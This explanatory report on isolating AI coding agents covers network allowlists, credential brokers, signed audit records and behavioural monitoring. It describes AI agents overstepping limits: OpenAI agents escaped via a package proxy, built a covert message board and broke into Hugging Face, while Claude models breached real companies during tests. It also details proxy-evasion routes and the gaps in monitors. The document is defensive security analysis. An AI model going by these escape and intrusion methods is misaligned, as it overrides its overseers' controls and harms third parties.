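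A company's internal databases, dashboards and test servers have private addresses, such as those that begin with 10 or 192.168, and many accept requests from anywhere inside the network. Blocking the agent's direct connections to them is not enough, because the proxy also makes connections, often with wider network access. A hijacked agent could ask the proxy for a permitted name that resolves to a private address. Boundary-Bench's list, for example, permits every name under amazonaws.com, including those of companies' internal load balancers on Amazon's cloud, which resolve to private addresses.

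Boundary-Bench therefore checks the name before the lookup and the address after it. Winninger doesn't describe a check after the lookup, and his rule against private addresses covers connections from the agent's account, not those the proxy makes for it. His shorter allowlist reduces the risk, since an attacker would need a listed name that resolves to a private address.

Ghosh also deals with a domain owner who changes the domain's address between the check and the connection. The proxy looks up each name once and connects to the address it checked, much as Sandlock keeps one address for a whole run. The proxy also blocks connections to the host's own addresses, since a service meant only for the developer may be running there. But on many cloud machines, the public address does not appear in the machine's network settings, so the operator has to block it by hand.

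### What a domain allowlist cannot see

When web traffic is encrypted, a proxy that filters by domain can detect the domain, port, time and amount of data, but not the page or the content. If github.com is permitted, the proxy allows both downloading a library from it and pushing the company's code to a stranger's repository there.

Many approved sites accept uploads. Boundary-Bench's list includes GitHub's service for sharing snippets, Amazon's and Google's storage, and monitoring services built to receive data. Anyone can open an account on these services, so an agent allowed to reach the domain can also reach an attacker's account there. Other approved sites can act as relays. Ghosh gives the example of the public proxy for Go packages, which fetches a package from whatever server the package's name points to. That server may belong to an attacker, and the request can carry data from the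 project.

Boundary-Bench also shows how much a long allowlist lets through. Its official solutions relied on 30 outside domains, and Davidovich and colleagues left 21 of them off the list. Only one task became impossible, because permitted domains had equivalent files for all the others. In one case, the agent could not download a model from Hugging Face, but a byte-identical copy was available in Amazon's storage. The breadth that makes such a list convenient for developers also helps a thief. Docker concludes, in a post that @IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃* summarises in Japanese, that default deny with a long allowlist is closer to default allow than it looks.

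A program may get around a check on domain names by asking the proxy for a permitted site and then naming a different one when it sets up encryption. Large hosting companies serve many sites from the same addresses, so the second name can decide which site answers. Ghosh's proxy reads the opening message of each encrypted connection and requires the two names to match.

A newer standard, Encrypted Client Hello, hides that second name. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) explains that an observer can then tell that someone has connected to a provider such as Cloudflare, but not which of its sites they are using. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, added support in April 2026, so more ordinary programs may start to use the standard. Ghosh's proxy refuses these connections, which may cause tools based on the Chromium browser to fail.

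### What traffic inspection adds and what it breaks

A proxy can read encrypted traffic if the sandbox accepts certificates that the proxy issues. The proxy poses as the destination, decrypts the request, examines it, and encrypts it again for the real site. This allows much finer rules, such as letting an agent read from any GitHub repository but write to only one. OpenShell can apply rules to the method and path of each request in this way. Investigators can also see the full web address of each request instead of just the domain, and the proxy can search the content for known secrets.

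Some programs accept only one particular certificate from a site and fail when the proxy presents another. Ghosh's proxy also supports only HTTP/1.1, an older version of the web's protocol, on the connections it reads. It blocks partial downloads and WebSocket, which keeps a two-way channel open, on connections that carry a stored key. Developers may need exceptions for tools that worked before, and each exception adds a connection that the proxy does not read.

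Inspection also makes the proxy a target, because it holds the agent's traffic in readable form and anyone who steals its certificate-signing key could impersonate sites to the sandbox. Ghosh limits this danger by creating a separate signing key for each sandbox, valid only for the sites whose traffic the proxy must read. Winninger leaves ordinary web traffic encrypted and inspects only the agent's exchanges with its model, using a small language model to check for prompt injection. He describes this check as a proof of concept.

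Inspection cannot reveal everything, since an agent can encrypt or disguise data before sending it. Ghosh's proxy detects a stored key in several common encodings, but it does little against a program that scrambles the company's source code first. So a short allowlist is useful even when the proxy can read the traffic.

### Keys that the agent uses but never holds

An agent usually needs a key for its model provider and another for the code host. If these keys are in its environment, any program it runs can read them and send them elsewhere.

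Defenders may have almost no time to react to a stolen key. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) describes an experiment by Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University, who published 300 software images containing decoy keys. In the first round of 100 images, bots tried the Amazon keys after a median of 51 seconds. Bots constantly watch the public registries that held these images, so a key stolen from one agent might go unused for longer. Bots emptied the accounts behind unrestricted OpenAI and Anthropic keys but never ran up charges on keys with restricted permissions.

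A credential broker is a service outside the sandbox that adds a key to an approved request, so the agent never holds the key. In Tracekit Box, a developer gives the host a GitHub token and restricts it to one site, api.github.com, and one header, the part of a web request that carries the login. The agent gets only a placeholder, a meaningless string that it uses as if it were the token. When the agent sends a request with the placeholder, the proxy checks the destination, swaps in the real token and forwards the request. It also removes the token from the reply in case the site has repeated it.

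The proxy blocks a request if the placeholder appears in another header, or in a request to another site whose traffic it reads. The placeholder could still leave through a connection that the proxy does not read, but it would be useless to the recipient. The broker must read and change the request to swap the placeholder for the key, so it needs traffic inspection for at least the sites that receive keys.

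A broker prevents the theft of a key, but a hijacked agent can still do anything the key permits while the agent is running, such as delete a branch or read another repository. @IT points out that Docker Sandboxes lets sandboxed code use the developer's SSH keys through a forwarded connection but not copy them. Teams should therefore limit each key to what the task needs, even if the agent never sees it.

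### The flaw in Docker Sandboxes

A broker must check that each key goes only to the right destination. Docker Sandboxes did not do this reliably until 30 November 2026, when Peyton Kennedy, who found the flaw, described it in Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*. The flaw involved agent kits, packaged agent configurations that third parties can write. After a developer approved a kit once, a later update to it could send the developer's real key to an attacker. Docker promises that keys never enter the sandbox, but that did not prevent the leak because the broker sent the keys straight from the host.

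When the developer approved a kit, Docker recorded which domains could receive the key. On later runs, it checked only that the developer had approved the service, as IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务* explains. It did not compare the destination with the recorded domains, according to SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026). An updated kit could name a new server, and the broker would add the key without asking again. The log then showed an ordinary permitted connection and did not indicate that it had carried a key.

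PCQuest reports that versions from 0.43.0 up to, but not including, 0.55.0 were affected, and that keys for 13 services were at risk, including Anthropic, OpenAI, GitHub, Google and Cursor. Kennedy demonstrated the attack with a test Anthropic key, and the published findings do not confirm widespread exploitation. Endor Labs confirms the single approval, the exposure of real keys and the fix in version 0.55.0. The starting version and the list of services come from press reports.

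Docker released the fix on 30 November. According to IT之家, it restricts keys and OAuth logins (which give a program access without a password) to the destinations approved for each, and treats an approval with no recorded destination as missing. Developers who ran outside kits on an affected version cannot rely on a clean log and would be safer replacing their keys, because the log never recorded when the broker added a key.

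The developer's approval of one version of a kit carried over to the next, though the microVM's isolation never failed. Trent found a similar weakness in agents' plugins. A broker needs to check the destination of every request and log every use of a key.

### Returned code and the files that run by themselves

A workflow file, like the build scripts and Git hooks an agent can leave in a project folder, can run outside the sandbox without anyone deciding to run it. It contains instructions that the code host follows whenever someone pushes a change. The sandbox's network rules do not apply to the build runner that carries out these instructions, and the runner may hold deployment keys. An agent with no route to production could therefore edit the file so that the runner connects to production or sends its keys to a stranger.

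Tracekit Box requires explicit consent before an agent's changes to such files reach the developer's copy of the project.

| Kind of file | Examples | What a malicious change could do |
|---|---|---|
| Build and automation | GitHub and GitLab workflow files, pre-commit settings | Run commands on a build runner or at each commit |
| Git behaviour | .gitignore, .gitattributes, .gitmodules | Hide files from Git, alter how it handles them, or pull in another repository |
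| Settings for the next run | Tracekit Box settings, dev container files, VS Code tasks | Loosen the next sandbox or run commands on the developer's machine |
| Credentials | .npmrc, .netrc, key files | Replace a login or redirect package downloads |

The riskiest way to return an agent's work to the developer is through a live shared folder, which is the default in Docker Sandboxes. @IT notes that a malicious Git hook in such a folder would not appear in Git's list of changes, and that an option gives the agent its own copy instead. The security firm Pillar Security reported sandbox escapes in four coding agents. In each case, a tool outside the sandbox trusted a file written inside it, so the escape did not require breaking the sandbox itself.

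Winninger gives the agent read-only access to the developer's repository. The agent clones it and works on the clone. The developer later fetches the agent's branches and chooses what to merge. Git does not transfer hooks or local settings during a fetch, so a poisoned hook stays in the agent's clone. But workflow files are part of the project, so they arrive with the branch.

Tracekit Box returns the work as a patch, a text file that lists the changes and covers only the project folder. The host first checks that it reads the patch exactly as Git would. It then requests a decision on each file and writes nothing unless every file passes. It writes the files itself, because letting Git apply the patch could trigger the developer's Git filters and hooks. If writing fails partway through, Tracekit Box gives the developer a list of the files already changed but does not undo the changes.

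None of these methods distinguishes good code from bad, so a backdoor in an ordinary source file would pass all of them. Keeping keys away from the code reduces the damage it can do. In Ghosh's example for GitHub, one job runs the agent in its sandbox with access to the model. A separate job, which holds no keys, runs the agent's code, such as its new tests. The job that can write to the repository runs none of the repository's code, so a malicious test cannot steal the key that could publish it.

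### Tracekit Box: a signed decision at every exit

In Tracekit Box, commands, network requests, keys, model calls and returned files must all pass through the host, which requests a decision on each from a separate program, the signer. The signer, which the agent cannot access, applies a policy and cryptographically signs its decision.

When the agent requests a site that is not on the allowlist, the signer first checks whether its policy forbids the connection. If it doesn't, the request waits up to two minutes for approval from a person on the host, which nothing inside the sandbox can give. If the person approves, the proxy looks up the name, checks the address and connects. Before forwarding any of the agent's data, it confirms that the encrypted connection names the same site. For a site on the allowlist, the proxy looks up the name and checks the address before the signer checks its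 policy, and no person has to approve the request.

The signer receives the exact command line before the host runs it in the sandbox, but not the further programs that the command starts. If an agent runs a script of a hundred commands, the record contains one decision for the script, plus anything those commands did at the other exits. Ghosh accepts this gap because an attacker who controls the sandbox could kill or deceive a monitor inside it. The record is therefore useful for finding out what left the sandbox, but much less useful for finding out why.

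Tracekit Box will not start without a signer unless the operator explicitly turns off recording. If the signer stops responding, no new command runs and no new connection opens. When a job ends, the developer can export the record as a file that anyone can check offline. The check shows whether someone altered the record after it was signed, but not whether the entries were true or the work was harmless. In all the runs that Ghosh reports, the signer ran under the same user account as the host program, so another program under that account could have forged entries.

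Ghosh tested the system with 13 scripted checks on real hardware, and it passed all of them in 28.5 seconds. The checks confirmed, among other things, that the microVM had no network card, that the proxy refused connections to the metadata address, and that a test server received a real key while the sandbox had only a placeholder. A separate demonstration produced 102 signed records, including decisions on 7 commands and 39 connections.

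Ghosh also used fuzzing, which tests code by feeding it huge numbers of malformed inputs. It exposed nine faults, six of them in the egress proxy, and Ghosh has fixed them all. In the most serious, an unusual form of web address could make the proxy add a real key to a request that the receiving server might pass on to a different site, and the log would have shown only the approved site. Docker's flaw had a different cause but a similar result, with a key sent to the wrong place and a log that looked normal. The part of a broker that matches keys to destinations deserves especially thorough testing.

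Nobody has yet tested whether a capable agent told to escape Tracekit Box could do so, and Ghosh has not measured how much the extra decisions slow an agent down. This first version also runs its microVMs without the jailer, an extra layer of confinement provided by Firecracker, the underlying virtual machine software. The maker's own tests are good evidence that the exits work as designed in the cases they cover, but only weak evidence that a determined attacker could not get through.

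## How have isolated environments failed?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's agents got past a network boundary by taking over a service that the boundary let them use. Anthropic's test machines had internet access by mistake, so its models had no boundary to get past.

### Why OpenAI's agents could reach a package proxy

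In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find flaws in software and turn them into working attacks. To measure the models' full ability, it had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, each run had its own container with a shell, Python and a way to install packages. OpenAI controlled network access separately from the container, to block unauthorised traffic and track what each model did on the network.

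OpenAI ran a package proxy inside its research environment so that containers could install packages without contacting public registries. The proxy was Artifactory, a product of the software company JFrog. Some workloads could also read web pages through a separate cache with central rules. A package proxy is safer than opening the registries to every container, but this one had much wider network access than the containers it served, so their isolation depended on the proxy doing nothing except fetching packages.

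### Shared credentials and writable storage

The problem began during ordinary training tasks, two months before the break-in. On 8 May, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that needed files in Google Drive, which the agent could not open. The agent tried to make the proxy fetch them and failed, but it left a file on the proxy. Four days later, an agent that lacked a protein database file guessed that another agent might have it, and left a note on the proxy asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until they were using the proxy as a message board.

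The agents did not need a software flaw to do this. OpenAI had given them one shared login for the proxy, which let them write as well as read, although an installer only needs to read. The containers had no connection to each other, but they could all write to the same store. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that reviewed the attack without payment from OpenAI, counted roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate. Its review concentrated on 7 to 13 July, so the account of May and June relies on what OpenAI reported.

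Agents also learned techniques from the message board. By 26 May, they had used a flaw in the proxy to make it contact outside addresses for them, relying partly on one another's notes. In late June, agents in an ExploitGym run found a flaw in how the proxy renewed logins and used it to give the shared login administrator rights. They then installed add-ons that ran commands on the proxy. What an agent learns about its environment is normally lost when its run ends, but here later runs could build on what earlier ones had found.

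### The rebuilt proxy

The agents' traffic brought the proxy down on 4 July, and staff investigating the outage found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had gained administrator control. OpenAI rebuilt the proxy, removed the shared login from new workloads, blocked the paths with known flaws and restricted the kinds of request agents could make. The new proxy came online early on 6 July. Less than 47 hours later, agents had reached the public internet again through a different, previously unknown flaw.

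The agents rebuilt their message board the same day, this time by creating folders on the proxy and putting their messages in the folder names. The new restrictions evidently still allowed folder creation, which installing a package does not require. OpenAI had closed the routes it knew agents had abused. Allowing only the short list of requests an installer makes would have closed this one too.

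### How far the agents got

The agents were looking for answers to their test and inferred that Hugging Face might host them. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into its production systems using login tokens that users had exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's own software.

The agents worked from a test application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open without a login. According to a Hugging Face summary reproduced in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, this outside machine had no direct network path to Hugging Face's cluster. The agents entered through the service that processes datasets uploaded by users, which ran inside production with access to secrets. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, an account by the IT company noze, the service had an allowlist for web addresses. But the allowlist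 covered only remote addresses, so an uploaded dataset could point to files on the service's own disk.

OpenAI reports that its agents ran commands on 41 of these production workers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on a single worker to having administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

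Ordinary set-up faults let the agents spread. According to noze, a configuration error had given one shared system account full administrator rights over several clusters. The workers could also reach the cloud metadata service, which issues temporary keys, and Hugging Face blocked that access only after the attack. Tailscale (2026), which makes the private-network software Hugging Face used, reports that the agents read a store of 136 keys. One was a reusable key for adding build machines to the private network. The agents copied it to outside sandboxes and enrolled 181 machines, each with the same access as a build machine. Anyone with that key could join the segment from anywhere, so the segment's security depended on how securely Hugging Face stored the key.

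The agents did limited damage compared with the access they gained. Hugging Face identified five customer datasets that they had opened, all apparently connected with the tests. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that this count covers only customer content, and that the agents also reached an internal database, credentials and source code. According to noze, they read the database but did not change it, and network records rule out bulk copying. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and the company's checks of its published software found no problems.

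Agents also compromised systems on OpenAI's own network. In one run, an agent replaced a trusted container image in the proxy's cache with one it controlled, though OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload ran the replacement. On 19 July, agents used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to escape from the proxy's container to the host machine, then moved laterally and gained administrator rights over a cluster. They also created public entry points that may have exposed part of the research infrastructure to the internet. The same day, agents running a different model found a signing key that earlier runs had left in a part of the proxy's cache that anyone could read, and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data or products. It has since required microVMs for all workloads in this environment and removed the package proxy from it.

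### Where the boundaries held

On 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine that hosted its sandbox. It then tried to connect directly to the internet, but OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection, which shows the value of a filter that the agent's machine cannot change. However, the agent then reached the internet through the package proxy, which the filter had to let it contact.

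The separation between Modal's customers also held. The agents completely controlled one customer's container, but Modal confirmed that they did not compromise its platform or isolation.

Inside Hugging Face, narrow permissions stopped some agents. One agent obtained a production worker's temporary credentials and could read information about that worker's machine, but the cluster denied its requests for secrets and for a wider view of the cluster. Other agents got further by finding credentials with broader rights. noze also reports that when direct outbound traffic was blocked, the agents relayed it through an application hosted on Hugging Face's own platform. As at OpenAI, the block on direct connections worked until the agents found a permitted service with wider access.

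### A boundary that existed only in the prompt

After OpenAI's first disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations during tests run with Irregular, an outside contractor. In these tests, the model had to find a piece of secret data on another machine in a fictional company's network. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access but set no limits on where it could look, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the machines did have internet access. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between the two companies, according to SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing*.

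*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) describes three cases in which models broke into real systems. In the most serious, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target, found a real company with the same name online and broke in through weak passwords and pages that required no login. Over four runs, it took credentials and opened a database with several hundred rows of production data. Mythos 5 published a malicious package under a name from the fictional company's set-up instructions. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran the package, including a security company's malware scanner, and Mythos 5 used the scanner's credentials to get further into that company. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 online targets and broke into one application, but stopped when it concluded that the system was real and unrelated to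 the exercise.

The prompt's false statement that the model had no internet access probably made matters worse. A model that believes this has a reason to treat any company it can reach as part of the test, and Opus 4.7 wrongly concluded in two of its four runs that the real company was. Anthropic therefore calls the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That description fits the set-up, but it fits Opus 4.7 less well, because that model continued after judging that the system was probably real.

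Trying to open an outside website from the test machine before each run would have exposed the fault. Boundary-Bench similarly probes its restrictions before an agent starts. Without such a check, the fault can go unnoticed for months. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that reached the open internet* describes a fourth case, from January, that Anthropic discovered only in August.

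Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, but the testers had deliberately given it access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The network worked as configured. The open question is whether a model without its usual safeguards should have had such wide access.

### Name lookups outside the filter

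In the September 2026 case, an agent in a training sandbox reached an outside chatbot through DNS, a month after OpenAI published its plan for tighter outbound controls. OpenAI had promised to restrict traffic to approved destinations and to limit indirect routes through shared services, cloud infrastructure and private network links. DNS is also a shared service, but it is easy to overlook because machines use it before almost every connection and administrators seldom think of it as a destination.

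### GitLab's four remedies

GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) gives an explanation of the OpenAI escape that also fits the September case. Teams writing an allowlist usually ask what data could leave through each entry. GitLab argues that they must also ask what each permitted service can connect to, because whoever takes over the service gains that access. The same reasoning applies to build runners, hosted sandboxes and tool servers.

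OpenAI's chronology shows agents misusing the proxy from the spring onwards, and the model that led the attack had been in training while the first message board and the route to the internet were open. GitLab, which wrote before OpenAI published its full report, places the compromise of the proxy within roughly the first half-hour of the test, which makes the escape look faster than it was. The argument about permitted services does not depend on the speed of the escape.

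| GitLab's remedy | Build runners | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Block every route on the package proxy that an installer never uses | Applies fully, but jobs that publish packages need a separate route and login | Applies fully, since an agent that fixes code has no reason to write to the proxy |
| Restrict the proxy's own outbound connections to the registries it serves | Applies fully | Applies, though a new project may need another registry |
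| Watch the proxy for unusual traffic | Works well, because builds repeat the same downloads | Produces more false alarms, because agents experiment |
| Treat any internal service that untrusted code can reach as if it faced the internet | Applies to any runner that executes unreviewed code | Applies, including to test databases and tool servers |

The second remedy would probably have done the most to keep OpenAI's agents off the open internet, whatever flaw they found in the proxy. A firewall outside the proxy has to enforce it, because by the end of June the agents had administrator rights on the proxy and could have changed any limit configured on the proxy itself. Even then, the rule might permit connections to outside registries, where strangers can publish files. The image that the agents planted in OpenAI's cache came from an outside container registry.

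Blocking unused routes takes little work, and it would have hindered the message board if the block had covered writing files and creating folders. But GitLab's list does not address the shared login. A separate read-only login for each run would limit what an agent can do on the proxy and show which run made each request.

Agents make simple traffic alarms less useful. GitLab suggests an alert for a series of requests for nonexistent packages, which is a reasonable warning sign on a build runner. But an honest agent may produce the same pattern by guessing at a package name or by trying one mirror after another, as the agents in Boundary-Bench did.

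The fourth remedy takes the most work. Internal services often have weak logins or old software because their owners assume that only colleagues can reach them. A team that lets agents run strangers' code must either patch and protect every service the agents can reach or block their access to it, and blocking access is usually easier. For a developer who runs an agent on a laptop with no package proxy, the first three remedies do not apply, and the fourth covers any service listening on the laptop or the office network.

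### Poor construction or more capable models?

Much of the damage followed from mistakes that security staff have known about for years. noze identifies three at Hugging Face: a shared account with excessive rights, a signing key stored where a compromised workload could read it, and a valid private-network key stored where programs ran. At OpenAI, a reviewer could have questioned the writable shared login and the proxy's wide internet access without knowing of any flaw in the software. Commenting on the Anthropic cases in SC Media, Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck says that permission must be enforced in the infrastructure and cannot depend on how the model interprets its situation. The agents were not unusually precise either, as most of their roughly 17,600 recorded actions failed, according to Fortune (2026).

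Willison puts more weight on the models. He thinks the best of them, without extra guardrails, will find a way in wherever one exists. The rebuilt proxy is good evidence for this, because OpenAI had removed the flaws it knew about and the agents still exploited a previously unknown one within two days. GitLab adds that the proxy's code is closed, so the model could not have studied it during training. Willison also points out that the release notes for a later version of the proxy credit OpenAI staff with finding eight separate flaws, though not all of them were necessarily involved in the escape.

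These explanations account for different parts of the incident. Poor construction explains why one compromised service gave access to the whole internet and one stolen key gave access to a private network. The models' skill and persistence explain why agents found and exploited those weaknesses so quickly once they started looking. Hugging Face takes a position between the two, saying that attackers working at machine speed make ordinary weaknesses more serious because they can test more routes and replace a failed one sooner. The Anthropic cases show that a configuration mistake can do more harm when the model on the machine is able to break into a company. They are not evidence that models can escape a sound sandbox, since there was no barrier to escape.

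OpenAI's tests also made agents unusually likely to probe the isolation boundary. In OpenAI's own evaluations, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had not been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent with a task it could not solve, plenty of time and no cyber safeguards had a strong reason to look for another route. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its production Codex harness and standard instructions could reduce the rate at which agents tried to attack outside infrastructure to less than 1% of the original. A developer's everyday agent is therefore much less likely to start such an attack on its own, but the experiments did not measure how agents behave when a prompt injection directs them to attack.

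## What does behavioural monitoring look for?

OpenAI's agents misused the package proxy for eight weeks, and staff found out only because it crashed. Behavioural monitoring should detect such misuse sooner. It involves collecting telemetry (records of processes, files, connections and tool calls) and searching it for signs of harm. Searching is the harder part because a coding agent's legitimate work includes most of what an intruder does.

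### Three records of one command

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent has to find made-up references in a bibliography. The agent uses a skill (a folder of instructions and scripts for one kind of task) that an attacker has tampered with. An added line tells the agent to run a script to refresh a cache. The script uploads the user's private SSH keys to an outside server, then runs the check the agent expected.

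The harness recorded a single tool call, which ran a script and finished without an error. The operating system recorded that the script started curl, a program for transferring data, and that curl opened a private key and connected to the outside server. A log at the network's edge would have shown an encrypted connection to an unfamiliar domain, but not that the connection carried a key.

| Source | What it records | What it misses |
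|---|---|---|
| Operating-system events | Programs started, files opened and connections made, including those of scripts and child processes | The request behind them |
| Harness records | Each tool call and, in a full trajectory, the messages around it | What a command does once it starts, and anything that runs outside the harness |
| Network logs | Destination, time and amount of data | Everything that stays on the machine, and usually the content and the program responsible |

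Operating-system monitors such as Falco, a widely used open-source tool, watch system calls. On Linux they often use eBPF, which runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel. An agent without administrator rights can't turn such a monitor off. But system calls don't show why a program made them. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a change to the machine's list of scheduled jobs is harmless or malicious depending on what the user asked for.

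Harness records are shorter and easier to read, but they can omit a lot. In another run of the bibliography task, one tool call contained a few lines of code that connected to a reference database 35 times. Some model providers also encrypt the model's reasoning, so the record shows the model's actions but not the reasoning behind them.

A hijacked agent can't edit network logs, because the agent's machine doesn't write them. But they can't reveal an attack that stays local. One attack that Bühler and colleagues tested added a malicious address to a project's Git settings but never contacted it, so the attack would have left nothing in a network log.

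In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 4,047 agent sessions and tested ten detectors on the system calls, the transcripts, and both together. System calls alone were enough to detect many attacks, but combining the records generally worked better because each revealed some kinds of attack that the other was weak on. Every agent ran in its own container, which made it easy to tell which events belonged to it. The study excludes agents built into editors and agents running directly on shared machines, where this is much harder.

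### Who issued the command?

The security and search company Elastic gave hundreds of developers Cursor. Elastic's endpoint software, which watches each computer for malicious activity, could not distinguish the agent's commands from the developers' because the agent ran under each developer's account. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes the remedy, a script that Cursor's hooks call at each step to log the time, user, machine, session and exact command.

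Suppose the operating system reports that a laptop ran a project's tests at 09:14:31. If the hook log has the same command on that laptop at that moment, the agent issued it. If the log has no such entry and the command came from a terminal window, a person probably typed it. If the agent's own process started the command but the hook log is empty, the hooks have failed or somebody has removed them, which deserves a separate alert.

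A monitor must recognise the agent before it can use a command's parent process in this way. In *AI coding agents are running on your machines*, research from the security company Sysdig, Hernández and Lo Prete (2026) found that three popular agents look quite different to the operating system. Codex is its own program, Claude Code runs on a bundled copy of the Bun runtime, and Gemini CLI runs inside Node. Node also runs many ordinary development tools, so a rule covering everything it starts would catch far more than agents.

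Behaviour alone may not identify an agent. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unapproved agents on company computers, pairs an agent with a "behavioural twin" that runs the same script with the same shell and the same pattern of connections, but contacts an ordinary service instead of a model. A detector that ignores which service is contacted has to flag both or miss both.

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) automatically links an agent's exchanges with its model to system events. It reads the exchanges before encryption and after decryption, then matches them to events using three clues: whether the event comes from a process descended from the agent, whether it follows the model's reply within 100 to 500 milliseconds, and whether it contains a filename, address or command that is also in the reply.

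These clues fail when the effect comes later. In a test by Bao and colleagues, an agent installed a scheduled job, which the system's own scheduler ran after the agent had exited. The job then opened a connection that gave the attacker a command line. The process did not descend from the agent, and it ran long after the time window had ended. Their tool, AgentLoupe, labels each file the agent writes with the model exchange that led to it. Any process that later opens the file inherits the label, so an investigator can trace the connection back to the original request. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) marks files and processes in a similar way but does not read the model's messages. Its record can show that an agent's work led to an event, but not which request led to it.

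Labels can also spread too far. If many programs read one file that an agent has edited, a monitor may attribute all their later activity to the agent. Bao and colleagues try to limit this by starting a new label with each independent request, but they have not measured how many links are false or missing.

### Eight warning signs

The upload and scanning events below are invented. The others come from cases or tests.

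| Warning sign | Example | Honest work that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Reading keys unrelated to the task | A script run for a bibliography check opens a private SSH key | Reading a project's .env file for its database settings |
| New or unusual destinations | An agent posts data to a public paste site to get a web address it can cite | Searching the web after the usual reference site gives no answer |
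| Large uploads | A workspace that is fixing one test sends 400 MB to a storage service | Publishing a software image |
| Internal scanning | A workspace tries the database port on 200 private addresses in a minute | Looking for a test database after a wrong setting |
| Programs set to restart themselves | A new macOS LaunchAgent, a settings file that starts programs automatically, runs a check every 60 seconds | Keeping a local development server running |
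| Tunnels | A program gives a service on the laptop a public web address | Showing a prototype to a colleague |
| Changes to the agent's own settings | An agent adds a hidden command to AGENTS.md, which later sessions read as instructions | Saving the project's coding conventions |
| Repeated attempts after a refusal | A sandbox blocks a command, and the agent turns the sandbox off and tries again | Trying another download mirror after the proxy refuses the first |

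Reads of files containing keys are so common that they mean little on their own. Elastic found that agents read .env files constantly, because developers keep connection settings there. It suggests measuring the usual rate first. If a machine normally shows about four such reads a day, twenty in an hour from folders outside the project are worth investigating.

Upload size is a good clue to a stolen database or code base, but it is a poor way to detect a stolen key, which is smaller than most web pages. After a refusal, the agent's next step is more informative than the number of attempts. An agent that tries five mirrors is still trying to download a file, whereas one that tries to disable the sandbox is trying to remove the restriction itself.

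The same alert is more useful when the agent runs in an environment with a narrow purpose. A tunnel on a developer's laptop may be innocent, but an agent fixing one bug in a disposable workspace has almost no reason to open one.

### Rules, baselines and sequences

A fixed rule describes an event that should not happen, such as an agent's process opening a private key. Bühler and colleagues use four groups of rules, which cover reading secrets, changing files outside the workspace, running programs from untrusted places or gaining extra rights, and contacting unlisted destinations. An analyst can see exactly why such a rule fired, but someone has to think of the dangerous event in advance.

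Some monitors learn a baseline from recordings of ordinary work and flag departures from it. Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, tested one that looks at how agents change their own memory, instructions and settings. For each file and type of change, it learns the average size of a change and the average time since the previous one. It raises an alert when a new change is two or more standard deviations from either average. If additions to a memory file average 200 bytes with a standard deviation of 50, an addition of 320 bytes is (320 − 200) / 50 = 2.4 standard deviations above average and raises an alert. A malicious sentence of 210 bytes is only 0.2 standard deviations above average, so it passes if its timing is also ordinary.

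Another baseline in the same study, STIDE, checks the order of system calls. It splits each program's calls into overlapping sequences of six and flags any sequence that never appeared in the training data.

A sequence rule looks for events that are suspicious in combination. An illustrative one for stolen keys might read:

```
KEYS  = private keys, cloud logins and other stored passwords
KNOWN = destinations this project has used in the past 30 days

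for each agent session:

    when any process in the session reads a file in KEYS
    and the task has no permission to use that file:
        remember the file and the time

    when any process in the session connects to a
    destination that is not in KNOWN
    within 10 minutes of a remembered read:
        raise an alert that shows the read, the connection
        and the tool calls that led to them
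```

In the bibliography case, the operating system records the key read, the network log records the domain, and the harness record identifies the session and the tool call. The rule groups events by session instead of by process, because one program may read the key and another send it. It raises no alert when an agent opens a key but contacts no new domain, which avoids many false alarms. It also raises no alert if the key goes to a site that the project already uses, or if a scheduled job sends it the next day. A longer time window would catch more delayed thefts, but it would also pair more unrelated events.

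### Why an agent's normal behaviour is hard to define

A conventional program can do only what its code provides for, so a monitor can learn its normal behaviour. Hernández and Lo Prete argue that an agent is closer to a human user, because its behaviour depends on a prompt that changes every time. In one session they recorded, the agent went through five rounds of work in ten seconds. The kernel recorded 64 program launches and several outgoing connections, but the developer saw only a single reply.

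On Elastic's machines, agents read files about four times as often as they ran shell commands, and the company describes most of their work as reconnaissance of its own code. An intruder exploring a computer would leave a similar trail. King and colleagues found that the typical harmless session matched the typical malicious one on the system-call measurements most useful for detection. The two groups differed only in roughly the top tenth of values.

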